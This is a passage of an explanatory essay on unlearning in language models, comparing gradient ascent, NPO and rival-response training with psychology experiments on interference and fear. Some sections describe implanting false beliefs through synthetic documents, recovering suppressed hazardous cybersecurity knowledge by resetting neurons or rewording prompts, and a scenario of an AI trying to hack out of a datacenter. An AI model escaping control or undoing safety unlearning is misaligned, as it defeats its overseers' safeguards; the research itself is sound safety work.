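In real models, Yin and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent drove the loss on the retain set into the hundreds within roughly ten steps. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which ascent on Harry Potter text raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, an older open model, to around 10<sup>71</sup>. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and a model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. A model with a perplexity of 10<sup>71</sup> does far worse than random guessing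 because it confidently predicts the wrong word almost every time.

Stopping gradient ascent early could limit the damage, but it's hard to know when to stop. Yao and colleagues applied ascent to OPT-1.3B, using harmful replies from an existing dataset as the forget set. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss on those replies had risen above 60, yet the model was still giving harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it returned only blank space to the same prompts, but it had also begun to give nonsense answers to ordinary questions. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used TOFU, a test built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove some of them. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can easily make a comparison model that never learned about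 the removed ones, by fine-tuning on the others alone. When the target was 1% of the authors, ascent came closest to the comparison model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would let a developer predict when to stop.

Melamed and colleagues give the best theoretical defence of gradient ascent. They proved that in linear classifiers and simple two-layer networks, a single ascent step of the right size on a training example brings the model close to one trained without that example. The proof requires the training examples to have almost nothing in common. Language models are far from meeting this condition, because the virology and ordinary biology they learn from share most of their vocabulary. Still, the result suggests that the problems with ascent come from repeating the step rather than from reversing the gradient.

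Huang and colleagues avoid gradient ascent. They fine-tune a copy of the model to perform even better on the forget set, measure how each weight changed, and move the original model's weights in the opposite direction. All the training is therefore ordinary gradient descent, which stayed stable in their experiments at settings where ascent damaged the model.

### Negative preference optimization

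The best-known repair of ascent is negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It minimises

*L*<sub>NPO</sub> = (2/*β*) log[1 + (*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*β*</sup>]

where *p* is the current probability of the old answer, *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability in the original model, and *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. As *p* goes to zero, the loss goes to zero instead of minus infinity. The push on the weights is the same as in ascent, multiplied by

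*W* = 2*p*<sup>*β*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*β*</sup> + *p*<sub>0</sub><sup>*β*</sup>)

*W* starts at 1 and shrinks as the old answer becomes less likely. In the three-answer example with *β* set to 1, the push is about 2% as strong as ascent's when B's probability has fallen to 1%. With *β* at 0.1, it is still 78% as strong, and as *β* approaches zero, NPO approaches ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

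On TOFU, NPO combined with retain-set training was the only tested method that could remove 10% of the fictional authors, bring the model statistically close to one never taught about them, and keep most of its general ability. NPO is now a standard starting point, and many later methods are variations on it.

NPO affects the speed of the model's changes more than their direction. In the three-answer example, *W* multiplies the changes to all three logits equally, so the model follows exactly the same path as under ascent, and B is again a fiftieth as likely as D when it reaches 1%. With many examples the paths differ, because each example has its own *W*, but NPO still doesn't specify what should replace the suppressed answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* found that NPO kept probability on close paraphrases more steadily than ascent did, because ascent eventually wrecked the model and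 made the paraphrases unlikely too.

*BLADE* (2026), a more recent method, trains the model to be uncertain about the next token of the text it is meant to forget. The gradient from this objective becomes exactly zero once the uncertainty reaches a level set by the developer.

### What developers use as the rival

The simplest rival response is an answer to a different question. Yao and colleagues combined gradient ascent with training on randomly mismatched answers, hoping that practice on grammatical sentences would help the model keep its command of language. This worked with OPT-1.3B. Plain ascent cut the rate of harmful replies from 47% to 1%, but the output was mostly one character repeated. Adding mismatched answers gave a harmful reply rate of 6% and much more varied text. With the larger Llama 2, adding them made the text less varied, so the benefit isn't dependable. *Label Smoothing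 Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a similar mixture, adding ordinary training on safe answers to steady the ascent.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted a more natural replacement, so they estimated what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict at each word. They did this in two ways. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books and see which words became more likely, since those words presumably depended on knowing the books. The other was to have GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic equivalents, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and record what the model predicted after the generic version of each passage. They then trained the model to make the estimated predictions after the original text.

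Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter in about one hour of graphics-processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for its original training. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to practically zero in 120 steps, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Eldan and Russinovich warned that the method would probably work less well on non-fiction and textbooks. This is a serious limitation for removing dangerous capabilities, because a virology paper has few invented names to swap, and most of what makes it dangerous is how it relates ordinary technical terms.

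Another option is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to everything in the forget set. This avoids teaching falsehoods, but the model learns the same reply to thousands of unrelated questions and can easily start giving it too often. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way say they didn't know the answers to common-sense questions. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, add that this reply is so unlike the model's usual answers that learning it requires larger changes to the weights.

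Mekala and colleagues trained the model on several plausible wrong answers to each question, which the model itself had written. They used several because a single one would teach the model to state a particular falsehood with confidence. When they tried to make the model forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, another language model judged whether its replies to questions about those authors were sensible and consistent with the question. The share that passed was 86% with plausible wrong answers, 65% with "I don't know" and 20% with NPO.

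Their method isn't purely rival training, however. It borrows the loss from direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model to prefer one answer to another, which raises the rival and lowers the old answer together:

*L*<sub>pair</sub> = −(2/*β*) log *σ*(*β* log[*p*(*r*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*r*)] − *β* log[*p*(*y*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)])

Here *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>), and all the probabilities are for answers to the same question. In the three-answer example, this loss lowers *B*'s logit, raises *C*'s by the same amount and leaves *D*'s unchanged. When *B*'s probability reaches 1%, the logits of *B*, *C* and *D* are −0.29, 4.29 and 0, so *B* is about three-quarters as likely as *D*. That is closer to a never-taught model than either pure method gets at the same point, but only by coincidence, because more training would push *B* further below *D*.

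The most elaborate rival response is a large set of false documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) described a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write textbooks, news articles and academic papers set in that world. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop it from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. O'Brien and colleagues have tried false documents about dangerous biology.

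Training a model on false documents changes more than its answer to one question. Models trained on the cake documents used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. For most claims, warning the model that its recent training had included something false made little difference. Claims that contradicted basic science took hold less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the error when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law, so it had evidently retained the correct physics.

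### What three logits leave out

The three-answer example treats each logit as a number that training can change independently. In a real network, logits come from billions of weights that the model also uses for other questions. The simplest case of such sharing is a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. An ascent step on one question then lowers the same answer's logit on every other question, in proportion to how many features the questions share. The example has only one question, so it can't show this damage to other knowledge.

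The three-logit model can't show savings, which is how much faster an altered model relearns answer B than a model that was never taught it. The three logits describe the model completely, so it has no earlier layers where a trace of B could survive. If two training methods ended at the same three logits, the resulting models would relearn B equally fast. Two real models, however, could give identical probabilities for every answer to a question and still differ in their earlier layers.

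Shared weights may also create exceptions to the rule that rival training never makes the old answer less likely than an untrained one. In Eldan and Russinovich's experiment, "magic" was a far more likely continuation of "Harry Potter studies" than "law" before training, but a less likely one afterward. "Law" may have been among the generic words they trained the model to produce, in which case the rule wouldn't apply. Or training on thousands of other passages may have made "magic" less likely here as well.

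Retain-set training can counteract gradient ascent and keep the old answer likely. Yin and colleagues tested 14 removal methods on TOFU, each on three sizes of Llama 3 model. They compared the probability of the correct token with that of its strongest competitor at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In a typical case from the smallest model, the correct token was about 2% as likely as its competitor in a model never taught about the author, and about 13% as likely after NPO. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the old answer remained stronger than in the never-taught model. None of those 41 models showed the deep block that ascent produces in the three-answer example. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, where the old answer fell below the never-taught level but the model also lost much of its general knowledge.

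## The case that a rival response makes removal last

A developer who makes "Biscuit" unlikely without teaching another name leaves a gap, and later training might bring "Biscuit" back. Teaching "Pepper" fills the gap in advance. Spelled out, the argument for rival responses has three premises:

1. If a cue loses its old response and gains no new one, the old response tends to return.
2. If the cue already has a new response, the old one has to displace it first.
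3. The more thoroughly the model has learned the new response, the more training that takes.

If all three are true, a rival response should outlast suppression, and more rival training should give more protection. People in the paired-list experiments did forget more of an old list the more they practised a new one. It is less clear whether the rest holds for either people or models.

### False facts among true ones

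The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a version of this in a 2024 essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. A developer would rewrite documents about a dangerous topic to contain false information, then fine-tune the model on them. If done well, this would leave the model unable to distinguish true facts about the topic from false ones, which Roger considers "almost as bad as not knowing any fact about the topic". In one of the essay's examples, an AI tries to hack its way out of a datacenter. If 90% of the software vulnerabilities it has learned about are fake, it will probably try a fake one and get caught.

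This plan requires the model to treat the true answer and the false ones as equally likely, whereas the three premises describe a false answer that prevails over the true one. Suppose a dangerous procedure has five steps, and for each step the model assigns equal probability to one true version and nine false ones. There are 100,000 ways to combine them, and only one works. But someone who can check each step separately needs at most 45 checks, nine per step. Roger similarly worries that people could catalogue the false facts, or ask the model many times and filter its answers against an outside source.

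A commenter on the essay imagined a "magical scalpel" that removed everything a model knew about Harry Potter. The commenter would not be surprised if this left a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a little training on Harry Potter restored all of it, and suggested filling the hole with synthetic data. Roger replied that the choice of data matters, because if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker could notice the pattern and swap the answers back.

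The simplest version of the idea has already failed. Roger and Aghyad Deeb trained models on every wrong answer to a set of multiple-choice questions, written out as plain text. They then retrained the models on some of the original facts and tested them on others. None of the removal methods they tried, including this one, came close to halving accuracy on the facts held back from retraining. One possible reason is that training on every wrong option lets the model identify the right one as the only option missing. Roger still thinks a more careful version could work.

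### SurgUn

*Forgetting is Competition* (Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces SurgUn, a removal method based directly on the psychology of retroactive interference. SurgUn works on models that make pictures from written prompts, and its main uses are removing copyrighted material and the styles of artists who want them left out. Such a model learns to predict the random noise added to a picture, given the picture's description. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time.

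To remove "bird", SurgUn trains the model on the prompt "bird" and minimises

*L*<sub>SurgUn</sub> = log *E*<sub>distractors</sub> − log *E*<sub>bird</sub>

*E*<sub>bird</sub> is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the noise in pictures of birds. *E*<sub>distractors</sub> is the same quantity for pictures of unrelated things, such as candles, cheese and whales. Lowering the loss pushes the model towards the distractors and away from birds, so SurgUn combines rival-response training with something close to gradient ascent. The logarithms divide each push by the corresponding current error, so the push away from birds weakens as the model gets worse at them, much as it does in NPO. A version without the logarithms was less stable and did more damage to other knowledge.

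The distractors are a fixed set of 100 concepts from five broad categories. SurgUn changes only one block of the network. Ranjan and colleagues chose it by testing which block let them remove a concept with the least harm to other concepts. Removing a concept takes five pictures of it and about 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

They compared SurgUn with earlier methods on a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. In a separate test, they tried to recover violent imagery with adversarial prompts. The SurgUn figures below are for Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used open model.

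| Method | Removed object no longer appears | Other objects still correct | Objects in various styles still correct | Adversarial prompts that recover violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| CA | 47% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| SalUn | 87% | 96% | 100% | 60% |
| SurgUn | 95% | 93% | 95% | 10% |

SurgUn was also effective against reworded prompts. After it removed "cat", the prompts "cat", "kitten" and "tabby" produced no recognisable cats, while "tiger" still worked 93% of the time.

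Of these methods, CA is the closest to teaching "Pepper", because it gives each removed concept its own replacement. It did worst at both removal and resisting attack. Ranjan and colleagues argue that sending a concept to only one or two substitutes leaves a way to recover it. After SurgUn removed a concept, the model's pictures fell into about 30 classes, with none dominant. This suggests using many varied rivals instead of one, although the methods in the table differ in too many other ways to be sure.

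A cleaner test varied only the number of distractors. SurgUn removed the target 95% of the time with 25 distractors and every time with all 100. Accuracy on other objects rose more, from 78% to 92%, and accuracy across styles rose from 59% to 87%. The extra distractors therefore mostly protected the rest of the model's knowledge.

The robustness tests changed the prompts or removed six styles one after another, but did not retrain the model on pictures of the removed concept, so they don't show how long a removal survives such training. Ranjan and colleagues themselves describe retroactive interference as weakening retrieval of an association that "is not erased". There is also evidence that removal from image models can wear off without an attacker. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) reports that training pictures a model had just forgotten became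 recoverable after later rounds of removal aimed at other pictures. Its remedy is to find nearby representations from which the model could recover the picture and suppress those as well.

### Does an occupied cue resist?

The three-answer model from the previous section is a simple way to check the premises. Suppose someone retrains the model after removal on B, the old answer, with the same step size of 0.001. The last column shows how many steps it takes to make B the most likely answer again.

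| Removal method | B's probability after removal | Steps of removal training | Steps of retraining to put B back on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival training on C | 1% | 45,500 | 2,800 |
| Rival training on C | 0.1% | 388,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascent on B | 1% | 23,500 | 2,900 |
| Ascent on B | 0.1% | 25,000 | 4,500 |

When B has a probability of 1%, the rival gives no extra protection. After rival training, the rival, C, leads B by about 4.6 logits, compared with 3.9 for the untrained answers, C and D, after ascent. But retraining lowers each wrong answer's logit in proportion to its probability, so the rival's larger lead shrinks faster. Each update closes the gap by nearly two step sizes after rival training, because B rises and C falls by almost a full step each. After ascent, C and D share the decrease, so each update closes the gap by about one and a half step sizes.

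More rival training does help, as the third premise predicts, but another 340,000 steps add only about 1,200 steps of resistance. The first premise doesn't quite fit the model, because the model always gives some answer to a cue, even if ascent leaves it with answers that nobody chose.

A real network has many layers before its logits, and training toward a rival response might cause lasting changes in those layers that the example leaves out. Any advantage over suppression would have to come from those changes, or from being able to train longer without badly damaging the model.

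### Fear that comes back

Experiments on fear offer a more direct comparison between removing a response and replacing it. An experimenter plays a tone and gives a rat a mild shock, and after a few repetitions the rat freezes when it hears the tone. In extinction, the experimenter then plays the tone alone until the freezing stops. In counterconditioning, the experimenter instead pairs the tone with something pleasant, such as sugar, so the rat learns an opposite response to it. Extinction is an imperfect stand-in for gradient ascent because it only withholds the shock, while gradient ascent pushes against the old response, but neither teaches a specific new response to the cue.

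Extinguished fear can return with time. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which Gregory Quirk tested different groups of rats between 0 and 14 days after extinction, and those tested later showed more fear. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* gives the usual explanation, that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the fear memory without erasing it. This supports the first premise reasonably well in animals and people.

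Some of the evidence that counterconditioning lasts longer than extinction comes from *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* (Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues, 2026). Its 48 volunteers saw pictures of animals and tools, and half the pictures from one category came with an electric shock. Next, 24 people saw new pictures from that category without shocks (extinction), while the other 24 could win €0.50 by responding quickly to such pictures (counterconditioning). Wirz and colleagues measured arousal by how much people's pupils widened. Between the end of training and the next day, the extra widening for the threatening category grew after extinction and shrank after counterconditioning.

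The result is fairly fragile. Only 15 people in each group had usable pupil data for that comparison, and the change within each group was significant only on a one-tailed test. Part of the drop after counterconditioning may have come from people no longer expecting money. Skin conductance, another standard measure of fear, didn't differ between the groups. The experimenters also tried to bring the fear back with three unannounced shocks, but this failed in both groups, so it couldn't show a difference between them.

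Other human studies have conflicting results. In *The effects of aversive-to-appetitive counterconditioning on implicit and explicit fear memory* (2020), Keller and Dunsmoor gave each person extinction for one category of pictures and counterconditioning for the other. They reported a smaller skin response to the counterconditioned pictures than to the extinguished ones 24 hours later. But in two experiments published in 2019, van Dis and colleagues found that counterconditioning made the cue less unpleasant without reducing the return of fear, which they measured by skin conductance, startle and how strongly people expected a shock.

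Experiments on rats can wait much longer before retesting fear. In *Amygdala-ventral striatum circuit activation decreases long-term fear* (2016), one group of rats had four sessions of extinction, while another had two sessions of extinction and then two in which the tone also predicted a reward. The experimenters tested fear again after nearly two months. Wirz and colleagues cite similar rodent studies as evidence that counterconditioning can reduce the return of fear, though they note that earlier rodent studies found it as prone to relapse as extinction.

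The strongest evidence against the rival response comes from testing animals outside the place where their fear was removed. Holmes, Leung and Westbrook (2016), in *Counterconditioned fear responses exhibit greater renewal than extinguished fear responses*, taught rats to fear a cue in one chamber, then removed the fear in another chamber, either by extinction or by pairing the cue with sugar. When the rats returned to the original chamber, those that had received sugar froze more. A second experiment used both treatments on each rat, with different cues, and found the same.

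The original chamber may have mattered because the rats had received shocks there and never sugar. Holmes and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with two treatment chambers that had the same history of sugar and no shocks. They treated some cues in one chamber and some in the other, then tested cues in both. The counterconditioned cue produced less fear than the extinguished cue in the chamber where it had been treated, but more fear in the other chamber.

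Holmes and colleagues suggest that two opposite outcomes may be easier to keep apart than an outcome and its absence, so counterconditioning may preserve the original meaning better. But Wirz and colleagues cite a human study in which counterconditioning reduced the return of learned food–allergy associations in a new context a day later.

For language models, the change of surroundings matters more than the delay, because stored weights don't change over time. A developer usually tests a rival response with questions much like those used to train it. If models resembled Holmes's rats, the rival response would work best in those tests, and an unfamiliar setting could bring back more of the old answer than it would after suppression.

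A surprise memory test by Wirz and colleagues gives another reason for caution. After counterconditioning, people recognised pictures from the threatening category better than those from the safe one, even among pictures they had seen before any money was offered. Their scores, corrected for guessing, were 0.40 and 0.31. After extinction, the scores were 0.33 and 0.30, too close to count as a difference. Counterconditioning seems to have replaced the reaction while strengthening memory of the original episode. That may be acceptable in therapy, where the patient wants to stop being afraid, but an AI developer wants to remove the knowledge itself.

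### Pushing a memory away or thinking of something else

In a different kind of experiment, people try to keep a memory out of mind. This is closer to gradient ascent because the effort targets the old response itself. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) describes the think/no-think procedure. People learn several dozen word pairs, then see the first word of most pairs and are told either to recall the second or to avoid thinking about it. In a surprise test at the end, they remember the words they avoided less well than words from pairs they did not see in the middle phase.

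Trying to suppress a memory can have a small effect on later recall. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, people recalled 95% of the words from pairs they had left alone and 89.7% of those they had repeatedly tried to suppress.

People can avoid a memory by blanking it out, known as direct suppression, or by thinking of something else, known as thought substitution. Benoit and Anderson (2012) compared the two in *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*. They taught people 36 word pairs such as "beach–Africa" and had them avoid remembering a third, recall a third and leave a third alone. Eighteen people used direct suppression and 18 used thought substitution, all in a brain scanner.

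*Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting* reports that the two groups forgot similar amounts, but only direct suppression reduced activity in the hippocampus, a region that helps retrieve memories. According to *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, hippocampal activity during thought substitution stays level or rises, presumably because people have to retrieve the substitute.

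So a rival thought is no better than suppression when the test comes straight afterwards. The argument for rivals is about what happens later, but there is little evidence comparing the two strategies after days or weeks. Some machine-learning researchers have instead based their approach on suppression. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens its method to a combination of think/no-think, which makes a particular memory harder to detect, and practice that strengthens the knowledge worth keeping.

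### Networks that overwrite what they knew

Supporters of rival responses could answer that people are the wrong comparison, because artificial networks lose old learning much more easily. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on problems involving two, and after a single round it could no longer answer the old ones properly.

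McCloskey and Cohen also tried to reproduce Barnes and Underwood's experiment with a network. People could still recall about half the old answers after practicing the new list, but the same amount of practice left the network able to recall almost none. Asked for an old answer, it tended to produce something like the new one. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff found similarly drastic forgetting in small and large networks, even of well-learned material. This forgetting is called catastrophic interference, and it happens because new training changes the weights that store the old learning.

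If language models behaved like this, the human experiments would badly underestimate a rival response. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) gives some evidence that facts interfere with each other in a modern model's weights. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 14,267 questions and counted the closely related items for each. The model answered every question correctly when there were fewer than 50 related items, but only 11% when there were more than 1,000. This is a correlation, and questions with many related items may be harder for other reasons, such as asking about more obscure people.

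The old experiments are a poor guide to language models in one respect. McCloskey and Cohen's network started untrained and learned two short lists, one after the other. When they mixed the lists, it learned both. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington showed in 1993 that training a network on a broad sample of material beforehand also reduces interference. A language model's training is broad and mixed, so its old knowledge may be harder to overwrite.

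The rival response is also vulnerable to catastrophic interference. Anyone who trains the model afterwards can overwrite "Pepper", just as the developer tried to overwrite "Biscuit". The developer could protect "Pepper" by mixing it into a much longer training run, but that would cost far more than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Facts, skills and side effects

It is much easier to think of another name for a dog than to name a rival to a skill, such as finding a flaw in a program that nobody has examined before. Such a skill applies to endless new cues and has no single answer to replace. Roger replies that most skills depend on facts. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions, which call themselves, requires knowing certain patterns. A developer could remove those like any other facts.

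That would work best for a skill whose facts have no other use. Teaching a model false Python would make it worse at writing malicious software, but it would ruin the model for every other programmer. Roger similarly accepts that no removal method can let students practise for hacking contests while denying the same knowledge to criminals. Removal also cannot stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt, or from working it out again. Another commenter on the essay adds that models may store arbitrary facts and skills in different kinds of circuits, so a method that works on one might fail on the other.

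False rivals can also harm people who mean no harm. A vaccine researcher who asks about a virus might get a convincing falsehood, and would have less reason to suspect a problem than if the model had refused or produced gibberish. Roger raises this problem, and adds that a developer that plants falsehoods may find it harder to make believable promises to its own AIs, such as a promise to pay them. A company could give approved researchers an unaltered model, as Li and colleagues proposed, but everyone else would still get the model that gives false answers.

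Rival responses can also affect more than the topic they target. The false cake temperature in Slocum and colleagues' study turned up in oven software. When Ranjan and colleagues used SurgUn to remove Edvard Munch's style, the model could no longer reproduce *The Scream* either, although nobody had trained it to forget that painting. This spread benefits an artist who wants to opt out, but in biology it could damage ordinary medical knowledge that is closely related to something dangerous. Bland or obviously fictional rivals would mislead fewer people, but they would be easier for an attacker to recognise and rule out.

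### When earlier material wins

One recent result seems to suggest that old answers have an advantage over new ones in language models. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models prompts that assigned a value to each of 46 categories, such as "impressionism" for visual art, and then kept changing the values. Afterwards they asked for either the first value or the latest. When each category had appeared 300 times, the models gave the first value correctly about 25% of the time and the latest 3% of the time. All 39 models were better overall at recalling the first value, whereas people usually recall the latest value better on comparable tasks.

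When the models got the latest value wrong, 56% of their errors were earlier values from the same category. Larger models retained the first value better, but size hardly predicted how well they recalled the latest. If weights worked the same way, "Biscuit" would keep appearing in place of "Pepper", and larger models would be no better at keeping the rival.

But Chattaraj and Raj studied competition within a prompt, which they distinguish from the loss of knowledge when training changes the weights. Their suggested explanation is that later tokens in a prompt can draw on early ones, but not the reverse. Training has no equivalent. Each update changes the weights that earlier updates produced, which usually favours whatever the model learned last.

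## The case that both methods hide the old knowledge

On the second view, it makes little difference whether a developer makes "Biscuit" less likely or trains the model to say "Pepper" instead. Gradient ascent and rival-response training both use losses that measure only the model's output, so fine-tuning can change which name the model gives while leaving most of the link from the Hendersons to Biscuit intact.

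Losses that act only on the output seem to leave some knowledge in the model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried several of them on hazardous facts. The best one lowered the logit of the correct token to zero. It was extremely good at stopping the model from recalling the harmful answer, but the model could still recognise that answer among multiple-choice options.

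That loss uses only suppression, and there is less evidence about training with rival responses. Mekala and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization to favour a wrong answer over the right one. Sondej and Yang cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that direct preference optimization switches off unwanted capabilities without removing them.

### Low scores and surviving answers

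In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked for old knowledge inside models that other researchers had published after training them to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

Some of the 23 altered models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from blind guessing, on the usual test, which asks for a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the wording of the four options. Fourteen of the 23 models ranked the correct option first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before they were altered. Common sense may explain some of this result, since Sondej and Yang suspect that certain WMDP questions are easy to guess. Testing a model that was never taught the material would show how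 much.

Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after removal to find out how it hid the models' answers. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a running total that passes from layer to layer, and a more active neuron adds more of its pattern. The comparison showed two kinds of hiding.

In the first, cybersecurity text disrupts the model's internal calculations, leaving the later layers with little usable information. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.

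In the second, as in the blocked model from the dog example, the model seems to work out the answer partway through, and then something close to the output suppresses it. This happened with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and TAR (a method designed to resist tampering). All four had strengthened a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by up to several hundred times with TAR.

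Two further experiments give strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. In several of these models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again; one of the models has about 460,000 neurons. Removal training had also shifted the models' internal signals on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. With two removal methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct option ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Cancelling one shift can't teach a model hundreds of facts about hacking, so most of those facts must still have been in the weights.

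Taking a fact out of a network looks different. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, 凤凰网 gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons per fact. When they disrupted the neurons that recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. That model had lost the fact, whereas most of the 23 altered models still preferred the correct option.

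The 23 methods may not include one that teaches a rival response. 凤凰网 names six of them (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR, K-FADE and CUT) and doesn't describe any as doing so. The study is therefore strong evidence that suppression hides knowledge, but much weaker evidence about whether rival responses such as "Pepper" do too.

Sometimes a different question brings the knowledge out. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, but reworded questions and strategic prompts could still recover it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) puts the highest recovery rate at 84.3% of tests, so the typical rate must be lower.

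### Knowledge that returns without being retaught

If a model answers virology questions after being retrained on virology, the retraining may have taught it the answers. Doshi and Stickland (2024) largely ruled this out in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* by retraining on general web pages instead.

They altered two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, in two ways. LLMU is the method of Yao and colleagues, here reduced to gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, pushes the model's internal signals on hazardous text towards a fixed random pattern. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions:

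| Model and method | Before removal | After removal | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Cybersecurity scores followed the same pattern, going from 47% to 1% and back to 47% with Llama and LLMU. Doshi and Stickland also removed biology using Wikipedia articles, and in most of those cases 100 training steps on web pages were enough for a complete recovery. A random sample of the web contains some biology but is unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of specialised questions.

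All the scores after removal were below chance, which was a warning that the knowledge might remain. The altered models often failed to pick any option, but when Llama did answer a biology question after LLMU, it was right 59% of the time. Doshi and Stickland conclude that these methods teach a model a filter that stops it from answering.

Doshi and Stickland's experiment can't show how well a rival response would have worked. The closest thing to a rival response in Yao and colleagues' full method is training on randomly mismatched answers, but Doshi and Stickland left that part out because it suits question-and-answer data better than articles.

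Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut reported a similar effect in a small network in their 1987 paper *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. The network learned a set of associations, and later learning blurred them. When Hinton and Plaut retrained it on just a few of the old associations, the others improved too.

Each connection in that network had two weights. One changed slowly and held long-term knowledge, while the other changed fast and decayed towards zero. Later learning had shifted the slow weights, and that one shift had damaged all the old associations. Practice on a few of them drove the fast weights to values that cancelled much of the shift, so the others improved too. Because the damage came from ordinary training on new associations, this result is more relevant to rival responses than most modern results are. However, the new associations were not meant to replace particular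 old answers.

This resembles spontaneous recovery, except that a stored language model doesn't change with time, so the old knowledge returns only after more training. A closer match would be a network that held its rival response only in fast weights like those in Hinton and Plaut's design. Those weights decay with time, so the rival response would fade and the old answer could return without further training. Ordinary language models have no weights that decay like this.

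The size of the effect differs too. In Underwood's 1948 experiment, recall of the old list only stayed level, whereas Doshi and Stickland's models regained nearly everything they had lost.

### A network whose knowledge is legible

Researchers have to infer what knowledge remains in a large model from how it behaves. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough that they could read the stored knowledge from the weights.

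Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula. For example, it might take 16 on-off inputs and have to output yes if all four inputs in any of four groups are on. Each group, or clause, stands for one piece of knowledge. After training, some neurons have clearly higher weights on the inputs of a particular clause, and other neurons prevent false alarms. Anyone who looks at the weights can see which clauses the network has learned.

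Kodama and colleagues removed a clause in three ways: gradient ascent, a task vector and distillation. The task vector reverses the effect of extra training on the clause, much as Huang and colleagues' method does. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the original from examples that leave the clause out. They chose settings that reduced detection of the removed clause to zero while preserving the other clauses as well as possible. Then they retrained each network for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, and counted how many it needed to detect 80% of the examples of the removed clause.

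| Removal method | Retrained on the removed clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained only on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs; not reached in 54% of runs |
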